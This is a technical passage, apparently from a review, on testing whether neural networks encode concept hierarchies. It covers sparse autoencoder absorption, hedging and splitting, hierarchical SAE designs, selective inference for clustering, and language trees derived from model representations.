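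Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that every step towards it lowers the penalty. If the dog feature has absorbed a share δ of the animal vector, the sum of activations averages

0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20

In the proof, the dog feature's direction can be longer than 1. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, so representing a dog takes an activation of √2. The average is then 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

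The activation claim, that a specific feature is active only when the general one is, holds for the dictionary with p and c but fails for the one with p and p + c, even though the network is the same. Absorption happens here because every dog is an animal. A general feature that stays off for dogs is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the hierarchy.

In the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It didn't activate for "short", but a feature for the word "short" did. The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe's starts-with-S direction, about a fifth of the figure for the main S feature. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name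 the first letter. After the researchers removed the feature's component along the S direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented and used the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the S feature was inactive.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single specific feature dominates, so it probably misses some absorption. In a small artificial example where the parent concept varied in strength, the parent feature's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child was present, and reached zero only when the parent concept was weaker than usual.

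### Dictionaries that are too small or too large

Now suppose that the SAE has room for only one feature. The ideal choice would be p, which would leave an average squared error of 0.05, because the SAE would miss c in the 5% of inputs that mention a dog. But a mixture does better. For a feature with a direction u of length 1 and no constant shifts, the average error is

0.30 − 0.20 × (u·p)² − 0.05 × (u·(p + c))²

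This is smallest, at 0.038, when u leans about 13 degrees from p towards c. The component of u along c is then 24% of its component along p. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with one feature on data with the same probabilities and found a ratio of about a quarter.

This mixing is called hedging. Unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction error. A stronger sparsity penalty does not cure it here because dogs never appear without an animal, so mixing in some of c never makes the feature activate more often. Hedging also does not require a hierarchy. Two concepts that tend to occur together will mix, and if they tend not to occur together, a feature for one will contain a negative amount of the other. A parent feature that contains some of its child makes the two look related even if the network represents them at right angles.

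To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, continued training, and checked whether the old features moved more along the new ones than along random directions. Hedging occurred at every dictionary size tested but was much stronger at 4,096 features or fewer. Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

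A large dictionary can lack the general feature that a smaller one contains. Suppose that every animal belongs to one of five equally common kinds, each with its own added vector, c₁ to c₅. If the SAE has one feature, its best direction is that of the average animal, which a researcher would reasonably label "animal". With five features, it can use one for each kind and reconstruct every vector perfectly, with activations that sum to 0.35 on average. With six, it could represent p and the five added vectors separately, but every animal would then activate two features, and the average sum would rise to 0.50. The penalty therefore favors the solution with one feature per kind and no "animal" feature, even when the dictionary has room for one.

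Feature splitting occurs when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns several specific features in place of a general one. For example, one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for capital L and lower-case l instead of the expected single feature for words starting with L. Splitting is less misleading than absorption, since both parts are easy to identify. But a researcher who looked only at a large dictionary might conclude that the network has no general concept.

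### Why an optimal dictionary excludes perfect nesting

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, traces splitting and absorption to a single condition, which applies to any dictionary that no small change can improve. For two features A and B, the condition concerns B's activations on all inputs where A is off. B's average activation over all inputs is subtracted from each of these, and the results are divided by the size of the lowest value that B reaches after this subtraction. The range of the resulting numbers must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions of A and B.

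Let A be a complete animal feature and B a dog feature. Whenever A is off, B is off too, so the only number in the range is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two features must point in exactly the same direction. A parent and child at any other angle are unstable.

Absorption satisfies the condition because, if the animal feature does not activate on dogs, the dog feature can be on or off while the animal feature is off. For a dog feature that is active on 5% of inputs, the numbers run from −1 to 19, which allows every angle. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one part is a leftover category, such as "animals other than dogs".

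The analysis also predicts hedging. If a dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors, the dog feature must include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are at right angles. As the dictionary grows, splitting can continue until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature.

Dorrell checked an SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, an older language model, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features. When he applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, violations appeared, mostly as parent-child pairs. For example, a feature that responded to French loan words was rarely active in English but often active on French Wikipedia, where it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The same SAE can thus appear hierarchical on one dataset and flat on another, and the pairs found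 this way need not be meaningful.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and it describes an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best activations. It also rules out only perfect nesting, so a few inputs where the child is fully active without its parent are enough to make the pair stable. Dorrell concludes only that splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, because an SAE would split a hierarchy even if the network had one.

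### Designs that assume a hierarchy

Researchers have responded with SAEs that protect general features. The designs differ in how much of the hierarchy they impose.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder with nested dictionaries. It puts the features in an ordered list and requires the first features to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. For instance, the first 96 features must reconstruct it alone, as must the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all these sizes.

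In the dog example, let the smallest level contain only the animal feature. If that feature stays off for dogs, the level's average error rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so training now discourages absorption. But this level is an SAE with a single feature, and it can reduce its error to 0.038 by mixing some of the dog vector into that feature. Chanin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Changing the weights of the levels improves the balance, but both problems remain.

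**Matryoshka SAEs with nested sparsity.** Another variant uses the whole dictionary at every level but varies how many features may be active. The SAE must rebuild the vector from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. General and specific features can therefore appear anywhere in the dictionary. A parent can be active alongside its child at a level that allows many features, so there is less need for the child to replace it.

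*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, in which the SAE chooses features one at a time. It picks the feature whose direction best matches the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. If the vector is 2p + c and the dictionary contains p and c, it picks the general concept p first and the specific concept c next. This method suits a hierarchy in which broad concepts contribute more and each level is at a right angle to the one above.

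The order of choice does not guarantee that parent and child features are active together. Suppose the dictionary contains the animal direction p and the full dog direction p + c. If the vector is p + c, the SAE selects the dog feature, which reconstructs the vector by itself, so the animal feature stays off.

**H-SAE.** Muchane and colleagues built the hierarchy into the architecture, on the basis of the parent-child geometry that Park and colleagues had reported. Each general feature has its own small SAE for more specific features. This small SAE runs only when its parent is active, and it contributes one child at most:

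â = Σ over active parents j of (zⱼ dⱼ + the contribution of one child of j)

Here zⱼ is the parent's activation and dⱼ is its direction. The loss also includes a tenth of the reconstruction error from the parents alone, which encourages them to be meaningful on their own.

Muchane and colleagues trained hierarchical SAEs (H-SAEs) on a billion vectors from Gemma 2 2B. The H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than an ordinary TopK SAE, and one marriage feature had child features for divorce, engagement and weddings. They concluded that an SAE can learn a semantic hierarchy. But the architecture makes every child feature depend on a parent, whatever the data, so only the meanings of the features can support this conclusion.

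Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues, learns during training which child feature belongs to which parent. The features are arranged in layers, and each one's parent is either a feature in an earlier layer or an artificial root. A feature's activation is set to zero whenever its parent is off. The loss trains each layer, together with the layers before it, to reconstruct the vector. Periodically, training moves children that have stopped activating to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

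The gate guarantees the right pattern of activation, but Cao and colleagues had found that this pattern can link unrelated meanings, as in the case of time and politics. An even broader false parent was a feature without any clear meaning that was active on 20% of tokens. Most features that were easy to interpret counted as its children. The researchers therefore add a condition on directions. They train a probe to find the direction t that marks the child's inputs, then compute

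score = the smaller of t·(child's direction) and t·(parent's direction)

A high score means that both features help to describe the child concept. Tree SAEs contained many more pairs that passed both tests than other SAEs. This is fair evidence that the design works as intended, but weaker evidence that the network itself is hierarchical, because the gate enforces one of the tests and the researchers prove that the loss pushes the parent's direction towards satisfying the other.

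### Testing SAEs on a hierarchy that is known to exist

Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial vectors. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 known concepts. Of these concepts, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The concepts also have random correlations, and some are much more common than others.

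The researchers trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 features. They matched every feature to its closest concept and computed an F1 score for how well the feature detected that concept. Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries, scored highest, at about 0.88. Probes with access to the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

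Matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions but was poor at recovering the concepts. It seems to use slight, accidental overlaps between directions, which are unavoidable because 16,384 directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap, the other SAEs reconstructed the vectors less accurately. Matching pursuit reconstructed them more accurately but identified fewer of the true concepts. A small reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the network's concepts.

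The benchmark favours SAEs by making every concept a straight direction, as they assume. But it is also demanding, because the dictionary is only a quarter as large as the set of concepts, which makes some hedging unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic for language models. The scores concern individual concepts, so an SAE could detect most of them and still connect them wrongly.

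### Each architecture has its own blind spots

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that an SAE can recover only concepts whose arrangement suits its encoder, because the encoder determines where in the space each feature can be active. In a ReLU SAE, each feature can be active only on one side of a flat boundary, so the SAE works well only if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that also removes small positive activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so it works well only if the concepts differ in angle. It also uses the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of dimensions.

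The researchers tested these predictions on artificial clusters representing concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU features achieved a perfect F1 score on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

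This matters for hierarchies because a broad category may vary in more ways than a narrow one inside it. If animals need 30 dimensions and dogs need 6, no single value of k suits both. Hindupur and colleagues did not test such cases, because their clusters were mutually exclusive and a broad category overlaps with the narrower ones inside it.

They also designed an encoder that measures the distance from each input to a set of learned reference points. It achieved perfect F1 scores on both kinds of cluster, and its best features matched parts of speech and image classes more closely than those of the other SAEs. But it relies on concepts being separable by distance, and it can split a concept too finely. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each SAE architecture can reveal concepts that another misses, so they do not regard theirs as the best for every purpose.

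The assumption also affects what counts as finding a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form a curve or surface. An SAE that treats concepts as directions has found such a concept if a fixed group of features spans the space containing the curve or surface, while one that treats concepts as points needs enough points along it to show its shape. Two researchers who agree about the network could therefore disagree about whether an SAE has found the concept "animal".

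### Six SAEs on the same images

The most direct test is to train different SAEs on the same vectors and compare their hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) did this for six types of SAE: plain TopK, both Matryoshka variants, matching pursuit, H-SAE, and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to fixed groups of features. The vectors came from CLIP, trained on images and captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,100 features, and the comparison used the 64 strongest for each input.

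Most of these SAEs do not output a hierarchy, so the researchers had to construct one. For CLIP and DINOv2, they recorded activations on 500,000 images. They drew an edge from a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, counting strong activations of the child more heavily, a measure they call conditional co-activation. They then removed small fragments, features with a very large number of children, and edges that a longer path made redundant. They computed the scores on a separate set of images. H-SAE has its own tree, so they did not have to construct one.

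Unlike hierarchical clustering, which always produces a hierarchy, this procedure might not find one. With 64 of about 6,100 features active at a time, a typical feature is active on about 1% of images. Two unrelated features would therefore score about 1%, far below the threshold of 90%. The table shows the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at depth 3 or more | Greatest depth |
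|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 3.7 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 5.7 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | none |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 2.0 |

All six SAEs describe the same vectors, so these differences come from the SAEs. One researcher could report that CLIP has a deep hierarchy of thousands of concepts, while another using a different SAE could report that it has no hierarchy.

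The result for plain TopK is the best evidence that CLIP's vectors contain some hierarchy. About a third of TopK's features had a place in the graph, even though nothing in its design favours parents and children and absorption works against them. Most children were more specific than their parents. The result is consistent with Dorrell's analysis because his condition rules out only perfect nesting, and the threshold allows a child to appear without its parent in up to a tenth of cases.

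Grandien and colleagues measured how specific a feature is by computing how similar the images that activate it are to one another. A feature for tennis rackets, for example, should activate on more similar images than a feature for tennis. Their abstractness score is the share of parent-child pairs in which the child is more specific than the parent. Random pairs would score 0.5. The categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection with a known hierarchy, scored 0.94, so the measure works on at least one real taxonomy.

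H-SAE scored close to zero, far below chance. Its parent features were often fairly coherent, but its child features were not. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images for its children had no clear connection to it or, in one case, to each other. Because the children's images were almost as varied as random ones, nearly every parent counted as more specific than its children. Muchane and colleagues worked with text and used other settings, so their marriage example may still be sound. But the result shows that making children depend on parents is not enough to make the children meaningful.

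Some of the depth of the nested-sparsity hierarchy may also come from near-duplicate features. Specificity differed clearly between the top two levels but little between the levels below. About 1,700 features, most of them at the lower levels, were active together with a sibling in more than half of the cases where either was active. Other parts of the hierarchy were sensible, such as a branch that led from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs.

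For matching pursuit, the graph depended on how the researchers drew the edges. It was empty under conditional co-activation but contained about 504 features under masked cosine similarity, which compares how strongly two features activate. But the second graph's abstractness score was only 0.03, and a parent was active in just 12% of the cases where its child was, so this graph is not a hierarchy that the stricter co-activation rule had excluded. Matching pursuit also had the smallest reconstruction error of the six SAEs, as it did in SynthSAEBench, so it would rank first on that measure alone.

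### What stayed the same, and what the scores leave out

The number of features in each hierarchy varied little among the three training runs, by about 2% for plain TopK and 10% for nested dictionaries. Changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs and some scores, but hardly affected how the SAEs compared with one another. Leaving out the clean-up steps did not change the main findings.

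Two runs could each link about 2,000 features in different ways, so similar counts do not show that their hierarchies match. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

The main trends also held for DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Apart from H-SAE's fixed tree, nested sparsity gave the largest hierarchy for every model, with 1,976 features for DINOv2 and 2,905 for Gemma 4, compared with 833 and 854 for plain TopK. The order of the smaller hierarchies was less consistent. EWG-SAE linked fewer features than plain TopK for CLIP but more for Gemma 4. Matching pursuit produced only one parent and its children in two of the three Gemma 4 runs.

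All the designs still had a milder form of absorption, in which the parent and child features are both active but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but not this milder form. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than one without, even if it has more active features.

They conclude that good hierarchies are hard to learn because of how SAEs are trained, not because of the vectors themselves, as long as the vectors contain enough information. Similar trends across three quite different models support this. But the choice of model still affects the result. Plain TopK linked two and a half times as many features for CLIP as for DINOv2, and CLIP's training on captions shaped what the hierarchy contained. One parent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because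 English uses "pool" for all of them.

The scores might not expose such a grouping, because they measure similarity using the model's own vectors rather than human judgments. If CLIP places swimming pools near billiards tables, the two can score well as siblings. Grandien and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect the hierarchies as well. They also acknowledge that every graph except H-SAE's was built using only conditional activation, which may not reveal the best hierarchy in each SAE.

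## Which checks show that a hierarchy does not depend on the method?

Researchers can run five checks before they attribute a hierarchy to a network. One is to repeat the analysis with other methods, as Grandien and colleagues did with six types of SAE.

| Check | Procedure | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other choices | Repeat the analysis with every reasonable distance, linkage and preprocessing step | A branch that appears under only some choices | A bias that all the choices share |
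| Null data | Run the same analysis on data without a hierarchy | Branches that the procedure makes out of noise | Real structure of another kind, such as a line |
| Known structure | Run it on artificial trees, rings and grids | A method that misses trees, or finds them in rings | Differences between artificial data and a real network |
| Separate samples | Estimate parents and children from different items | A relation that comes only from shared items | Near-copies across samples, such as "dog" and "dogs" |
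| Intervention | Change a parent inside the model and test its predictions about the children | A hierarchy that the model does not use | A hierarchy that it uses along slightly different directions |

Repeating an analysis with a different method is informative only if the two methods could have given different results. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) proves that all linkages meeting two conditions give the same hierarchy once the trees are pruned. Single and complete linkage meet both conditions, but Ward linkage does not. Agreement between single and complete linkage after pruning is therefore not evidence about the data. Researchers also cannot safely rely on any one linkage, since *Chamfer-Linkage for Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (2026) reports that the quality of single, average and Ward linkage varies widely across real data sets.

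### Why an ordinary test finds groups in noise

Researchers who see two clusters in a dendrogram often test whether the clusters have different means. An ordinary test almost always gives a significant result, even if the data have no groups.

Suppose that 100 numbers come from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a clustering program splits them in the middle. The upper half has a mean of about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, a difference of 1.6. If someone had chosen the two groups before seeing the numbers, the difference would have a standard error of 0.2. A test that uses this standard error gives a difference of 8 standard errors and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. But the program put the high numbers in one group and the low numbers in the other, so a large difference was certain in advance.

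*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) points out that clustering half of the items and testing the other half does not solve the problem. The researcher has to assign the new items to clusters before the test, and does so by their values, so items with high values are again grouped together.

Gao and colleagues correct the test by considering only data that produce the same clusters. Their p-value is the probability that such data would show a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two clusters had equal true means. To calculate it, they slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and find the distances at which the program still returns the same clusters. In one example, the means were 4 apart, and the program returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The corrected p-value is the probability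 of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8.

Ward linkage divided 600 immune cells, all of one type (memory T cells), into three clusters. The ordinary test returned p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the data contained three real cell types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

The corrected test can also miss real differences. On penguin measurements, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species, but it also found no significant difference at the 5% level for three of the five pairs of clusters from different species. The test has little power when clusters are barely far enough apart for the program to separate them.

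The test also assumes that the data are normally distributed with a known covariance. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, remove the need to know the covariance. In their simulations, the ordinary test rejected a true hypothesis of equal means in 85% to 100% of runs, whereas theirs kept to the chosen error rate. Their method needs more items in the two clusters than the vectors have dimensions, so a researcher with a few hundred nouns and 2,048 dimensions would have to reduce the number of dimensions first. Both tests also assume that the items are independent, but different forms of the same word are not.

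### Testing the joins of a whole tree

A dendrogram of 500 nouns has 499 joins, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce many false positives. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, test the joins from the top down. At each join, they ask whether all the items below it could be a single cluster, which they define as a sample from one Gaussian distribution:

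1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the items below the join.
2. Draw many artificial data sets of the same size from it, and cluster each one with the same linkage.
3. Count how many of these data sets split at least as clearly as the real one.

One measure of clarity is the cluster index, the sum of squares within the two groups divided by the total sum of squares. Lower values mean tighter groups. The artificial data go through the same clustering program, so the comparison accounts for the program's tendency to produce two neat groups from any data.

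To limit false positives over the whole tree, they test a join only if the one above it was significant, and they lower the threshold for smaller groups:

threshold = 0.05 × (items below the join − 1) / (items in the whole tree − 1)

In the worked example, a join between groups of 43 and 53 points in a tree of 150 had a p-value of 0.020, using the height of the join as the measure of clarity. The threshold is 0.05 × 95/149, or 0.032, so the split counts as real. For 337 breast cancer samples from five known subtypes, the top two joins passed. The next had a p-value of 0.029, above its threshold of 0.018, so the procedure stopped with three groups.

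In simulations where all the data came from one Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the method wrongly found a split in at most 1 of 100 data sets per setting. The 5% significance level allows 5, so the method is stricter than that level requires and is likely to miss weak splits.

But a significant result means only that the items are not one Gaussian cluster. Items spread evenly along a line, as years might be, have no gaps separating them into groups. Splitting them in the middle gives a cluster index of 0.25, compared with about 0.36 for a Gaussian spread along the same line, so with a few hundred items the test would probably indicate two clusters. A researcher would need to compare the tree with a chain to notice the mistake.

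The choice of distance also matters. Kimes and colleagues simplify the calculation by using distances that stay the same when all the points shift or rotate together. Correlation distance does not meet this requirement, and neither does cosine distance, which is common in work on language models. With such distances, the researcher must estimate the full covariance, which is hard when there are more dimensions than items.

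### How often a branch comes back

Another approach is to change the data slightly and rebuild the tree, repeat this many times, and count how often each branch reappears. Biologists developed this idea, called bootstrap support, for evolutionary trees. The program pvclust applies it to dendrograms by resampling the items' features with replacement. It also adjusts the raw percentages, which tend to be biased.

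High support shows that a branch is stable, but the method itself can produce that stability. In the earlier star tree, which has no groups, average linkage still joins dog to cat first. Small changes to the distances would not change this, so the pair would have close to 100% support.

Low support can also be misleading. Kimes and colleagues simulated three clusters at the corners of a triangle in 1,000 dimensions. At one spacing, their own test found all three clusters in 100 of 100 data sets, and pvclust found them in none. At a wider spacing, pvclust found them in 52 when its adjusted values were used. The pvclust counts depend partly on the rule the researchers used to turn its output into a number of clusters.

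The meaning of the percentage depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling sentences or images tests whether the sample was large enough, while resampling dimensions tests whether the branch relies on a few of them. Neither tests whether a second training run would produce the same branch, and Nguyen and Kornblith found that different runs often grouped images differently.

### Measuring how far apart two trees are

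Researchers need a distance between trees to say that two analyses agree. Each internal branch of a tree divides the items into two sets, and the Robinson–Foulds distance counts the divisions that appear in one tree but not the other. The quartet distance counts the sets of four items that the two trees pair differently, for example dog with cat in one and dog with eagle in the other.

The two measures can give very different results. In a tree of 38 languages that adds one language at a time, like the single-linkage tree of points on a line, moving the first language to the far end changes how all 35 internal branches divide the languages. The Robinson–Foulds distance is therefore at its maximum. The quartet distance is only about 11%, because the only quartets that change are the 4 in 38 that include the moved language.

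Each measure needs its own baseline. Randomly reassigning the names in one tree makes the three ways of pairing four items equally likely, so two fully branching trees agree on a third of quartets by chance. An agreement of 40% is therefore weak evidence. Random trees with many items share almost no internal branches, so under Robinson–Foulds even one large shared group is notable. Both measures ignore branch lengths.

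### Density peaks in an image network

Some methods can report that there are no groups at all. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for groups in ResNet152, an image network of that period, by estimating how densely the images are packed around each point. They treated every local maximum of density as a peak, and the highest point on the border between two peaks as the pass between them. They kept a peak only if

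log(density at the peak) − log(density at the pass) ≥ 2Z × √((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)))

k is the number of neighbours used to estimate density, and Z sets the level of confidence. With k = 30 and Z = 1, a peak merges with a neighbouring peak unless it is about twice as dense as the pass between them.

The researchers applied this to 90,000 images from 300 categories. The raw images formed two main peaks, roughly light and dark pictures. By layer 34 there was only one peak, a result hierarchical clustering cannot produce. Two large peaks appeared at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artificial objects. After layer 142 these peaks split, first into groups such as insects, birds and ships, and then into single categories.

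The match with the categories was looser than this summary suggests. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. It was only 0.22 for animals against artificial objects and 0.55 for the single categories.

Doimo and colleagues also drew a dendrogram of the animal peaks in the output layer, with mammals on one side and most other animals on the other. The threshold applies to the peaks but not to this tree. The researchers built the tree by joining peaks according to the height of the passes between them, using a variant of average linkage that would have nested any set of peaks. The order in which groups appeared across the layers is better evidence of hierarchy because it does not depend on the linkage.

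### Languages as a test case

Languages make a good test case because linguists have reconstructed their family trees without neural networks. A researcher can compare a network's tree with the linguists' tree, though the two may still share a source of error.

*Similarity All The Way Up* (Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin, July 2026) compared trees of 38 Indo-European languages from 12 language models with such a reference. The researchers fed each model 7,500 sentences per language and compared every token's vector with a fixed set of random directions. Averaging over tokens gave each language a distribution over the directions its tokens tend towards. The distance between two languages was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the overlap shrinks. The researchers averaged this distance over all layers and built each tree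 by average linkage.

Their reference was a 2023 tree by Heggarty and collaborators, which uses expert judgments about which words for 170 concepts share an origin. They scored the match in three ways:

- The cophenetic correlation compares the heights at which the two trees join each pair of languages.
- The path kernel measures how much of the route from the root to each language the trees share.
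- The subtree kernel counts groups that have exactly the same members and internal structure in both trees.

The tree from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages. It also separated the Slavic languages, except that it placed the two Baltic languages among them. It paired Greek with Welsh, an error that recurred in two other models and that the researchers could not explain.

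BERT and RoBERTa each have a mainly English version and a multilingual version with the same architecture. The multilingual versions matched the reference better on all three scores, so training data affects the match. Across eight models, the cophenetic correlation and the path kernel also rose with accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.79, while the subtree kernel showed no significant relation. Eight models is a small sample, and more multilingual training could improve both the tree and the accuracy without one causing the other.

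The study used one distance and one linkage, so it does not show how much of the match would remain with a different distance or linkage. It also did not compare the scores with those for randomly relabelled languages.

Shared vocabulary could also explain the match with the reference tree. Danish and Norwegian have many written words in common, so a model receives many of the same tokens for both. Their distributions would overlap even if the model represented nothing about how languages are related. The reference tree is also based on shared words. In the Pythia models, the match began to appear within 100 training steps, when a model has probably learned little beyond which tokens are common. A direct control would be to build a tree in the same way from token counts alone. If that tree matched the reference equally well, the similarity would come from the text and tokens rather than from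 what the model had learned.

### Trees from weights and from speech

Shamrai and Hamolia (2025), in *Deep Language Geometry*, estimated how much each of a model's weights matters for text in a given language, and marked the more important half of the weights in each layer. They defined the distance between two languages as the number of weights marked for one language but not the other. They averaged the distances from three models and three collections of text, covering 106 languages.

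They then grouped the languages by k-means. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters match known groups, was 0.43 for branches such as Germanic and Romance but only 0.12 for families such as Indo-European. The clusters were also poorly separated, with a silhouette score of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This score compares each language's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

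Their main diagrams are minimum spanning trees, which have no ancestors or nested groups and always connect every language. Some links must therefore join different families, even unrelated ones, so the link between Turkish and Hungarian is weak evidence of historical contact. A missing link is also weak evidence that two languages are far apart. Ukrainian had no direct link to Polish, even though Polish was among its five closest languages in every model and text collection.

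In *Neighbors and relatives*, Törö, Suni and Šimko (2025) used speech recordings in 106 languages rather than text, and extracted vectors from a network trained to identify the language being spoken. The leading directions in these vectors partly separated male from female voices, so the researchers applied linear discriminant analysis to emphasise differences between languages. They then compared the cosine distances between languages with differences in the pronunciation of 40 basic words and with geographic distance.

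| Pairs of languages | Correlation with word differences | Correlation with distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| In the same family | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| In different families | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| All pairs | 0.48 | 0.41 |

For unrelated languages, geography predicts the network's distances much better than vocabulary does. A tree built from these distances will therefore group some neighbouring languages as if they were related. The average-linkage tree put Irish among the Germanic languages and Basque among the Romance ones.

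Törö and colleagues also tested how stable the tree was. They built 20 trees for 70 languages, using a different set of 50 recordings per language for each tree. Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian formed a group in all 20, but that group joined the other European languages in the same place in only 25% of the trees. Removing a language could also move others; without Breton, French returned to the Romance languages and Hebrew moved next to Persian.

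One study compared the tree with NeighborNet, a method that draws overlapping groups. Mongolian was in a Central Asian cluster in the tree but next to Korean and Japanese in the network diagram. Both methods used the same distances, so this difference comes entirely from the method.

### Which language groups recur?

Across the three studies, the branches of large language families appear more consistently than any larger grouping. Germanic, Romance, Slavic and Indo-Aryan languages mostly group by branch in both the text and speech trees, and the weights match such branches much better than they match whole families. Vietnamese is close to Chinese in both the weights and the speech recordings.

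Languages without close relatives in the sample change position from tree to tree. Greek is next to Welsh in some text trees but close to Spanish in the speech tree. Persian is beside the languages of northern India in the text trees but is grouped with Mongolian, Georgian and Armenian in the speech tree. The Baltic languages are among the Slavic ones in the text and speech trees, but in the spanning tree built from weights they connect to the Uralic languages, which include Finnish and Estonian.

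Script cannot explain the groups that appear in speech. It has some effect on text, where Slavic languages written in Cyrillic cluster apart from those written in Latin letters. But the text models group Hindi with Urdu despite their different scripts, and these two languages are also the closest pair in the speech study.

Geography and vocabulary are harder to rule out, because related languages usually have similar words and neighbouring speakers. The best test cases are languages spoken far from their relatives or close to unrelated languages. Afrikaans is a Germanic language of southern Africa, and its speech vectors are closer to those of West Frisian than vocabulary and geographic distance would predict, although the sample contains only 25 recordings of Afrikaans. Erzya, Moksha and the two Mari languages are Uralic but spoken in Russia, and their speech vectors cluster with those of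 the Slavic languages. Both descent and contact evidently shape the distances, but a tree gives each language only one place.

### Counting branches across 24 trees

None of the three language studies reports how often each branch appears across a full set of reasonable analysis choices, though this is simple to measure. Suppose a researcher has vectors for 60 nouns and considers three distances (Euclidean, cosine and correlation), four linkages (single, complete, average and Ward), and two kinds of preprocessing (no whitening, or whitening with a matrix computed from the whole vocabulary). These choices produce 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 trees. The researcher lists every group of nouns that forms a branch in any tree and counts how many of the 24 trees contain it.

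The counts need a baseline from shuffled data. To make each shuffled data set, the researcher can rotate the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, shuffle each coordinate separately among the nouns, and rotate back. This roughly preserves the covariance but breaks up the groups. As with tree-fit scores, shuffling whole vectors among the nouns is not enough. The researcher runs all 24 analyses on each shuffled data set. The table shows made-up results with 1,000 shuffled data sets.

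| Branch | Trees that contain it | Shuffled data sets in which some group of the same size does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 24 of 24 | 810 of 1,000 |
| All 12 mammals | 21 of 24 | 4 of 1,000 |
| All 30 animals | 12 of 24 | 30 of 1,000 |

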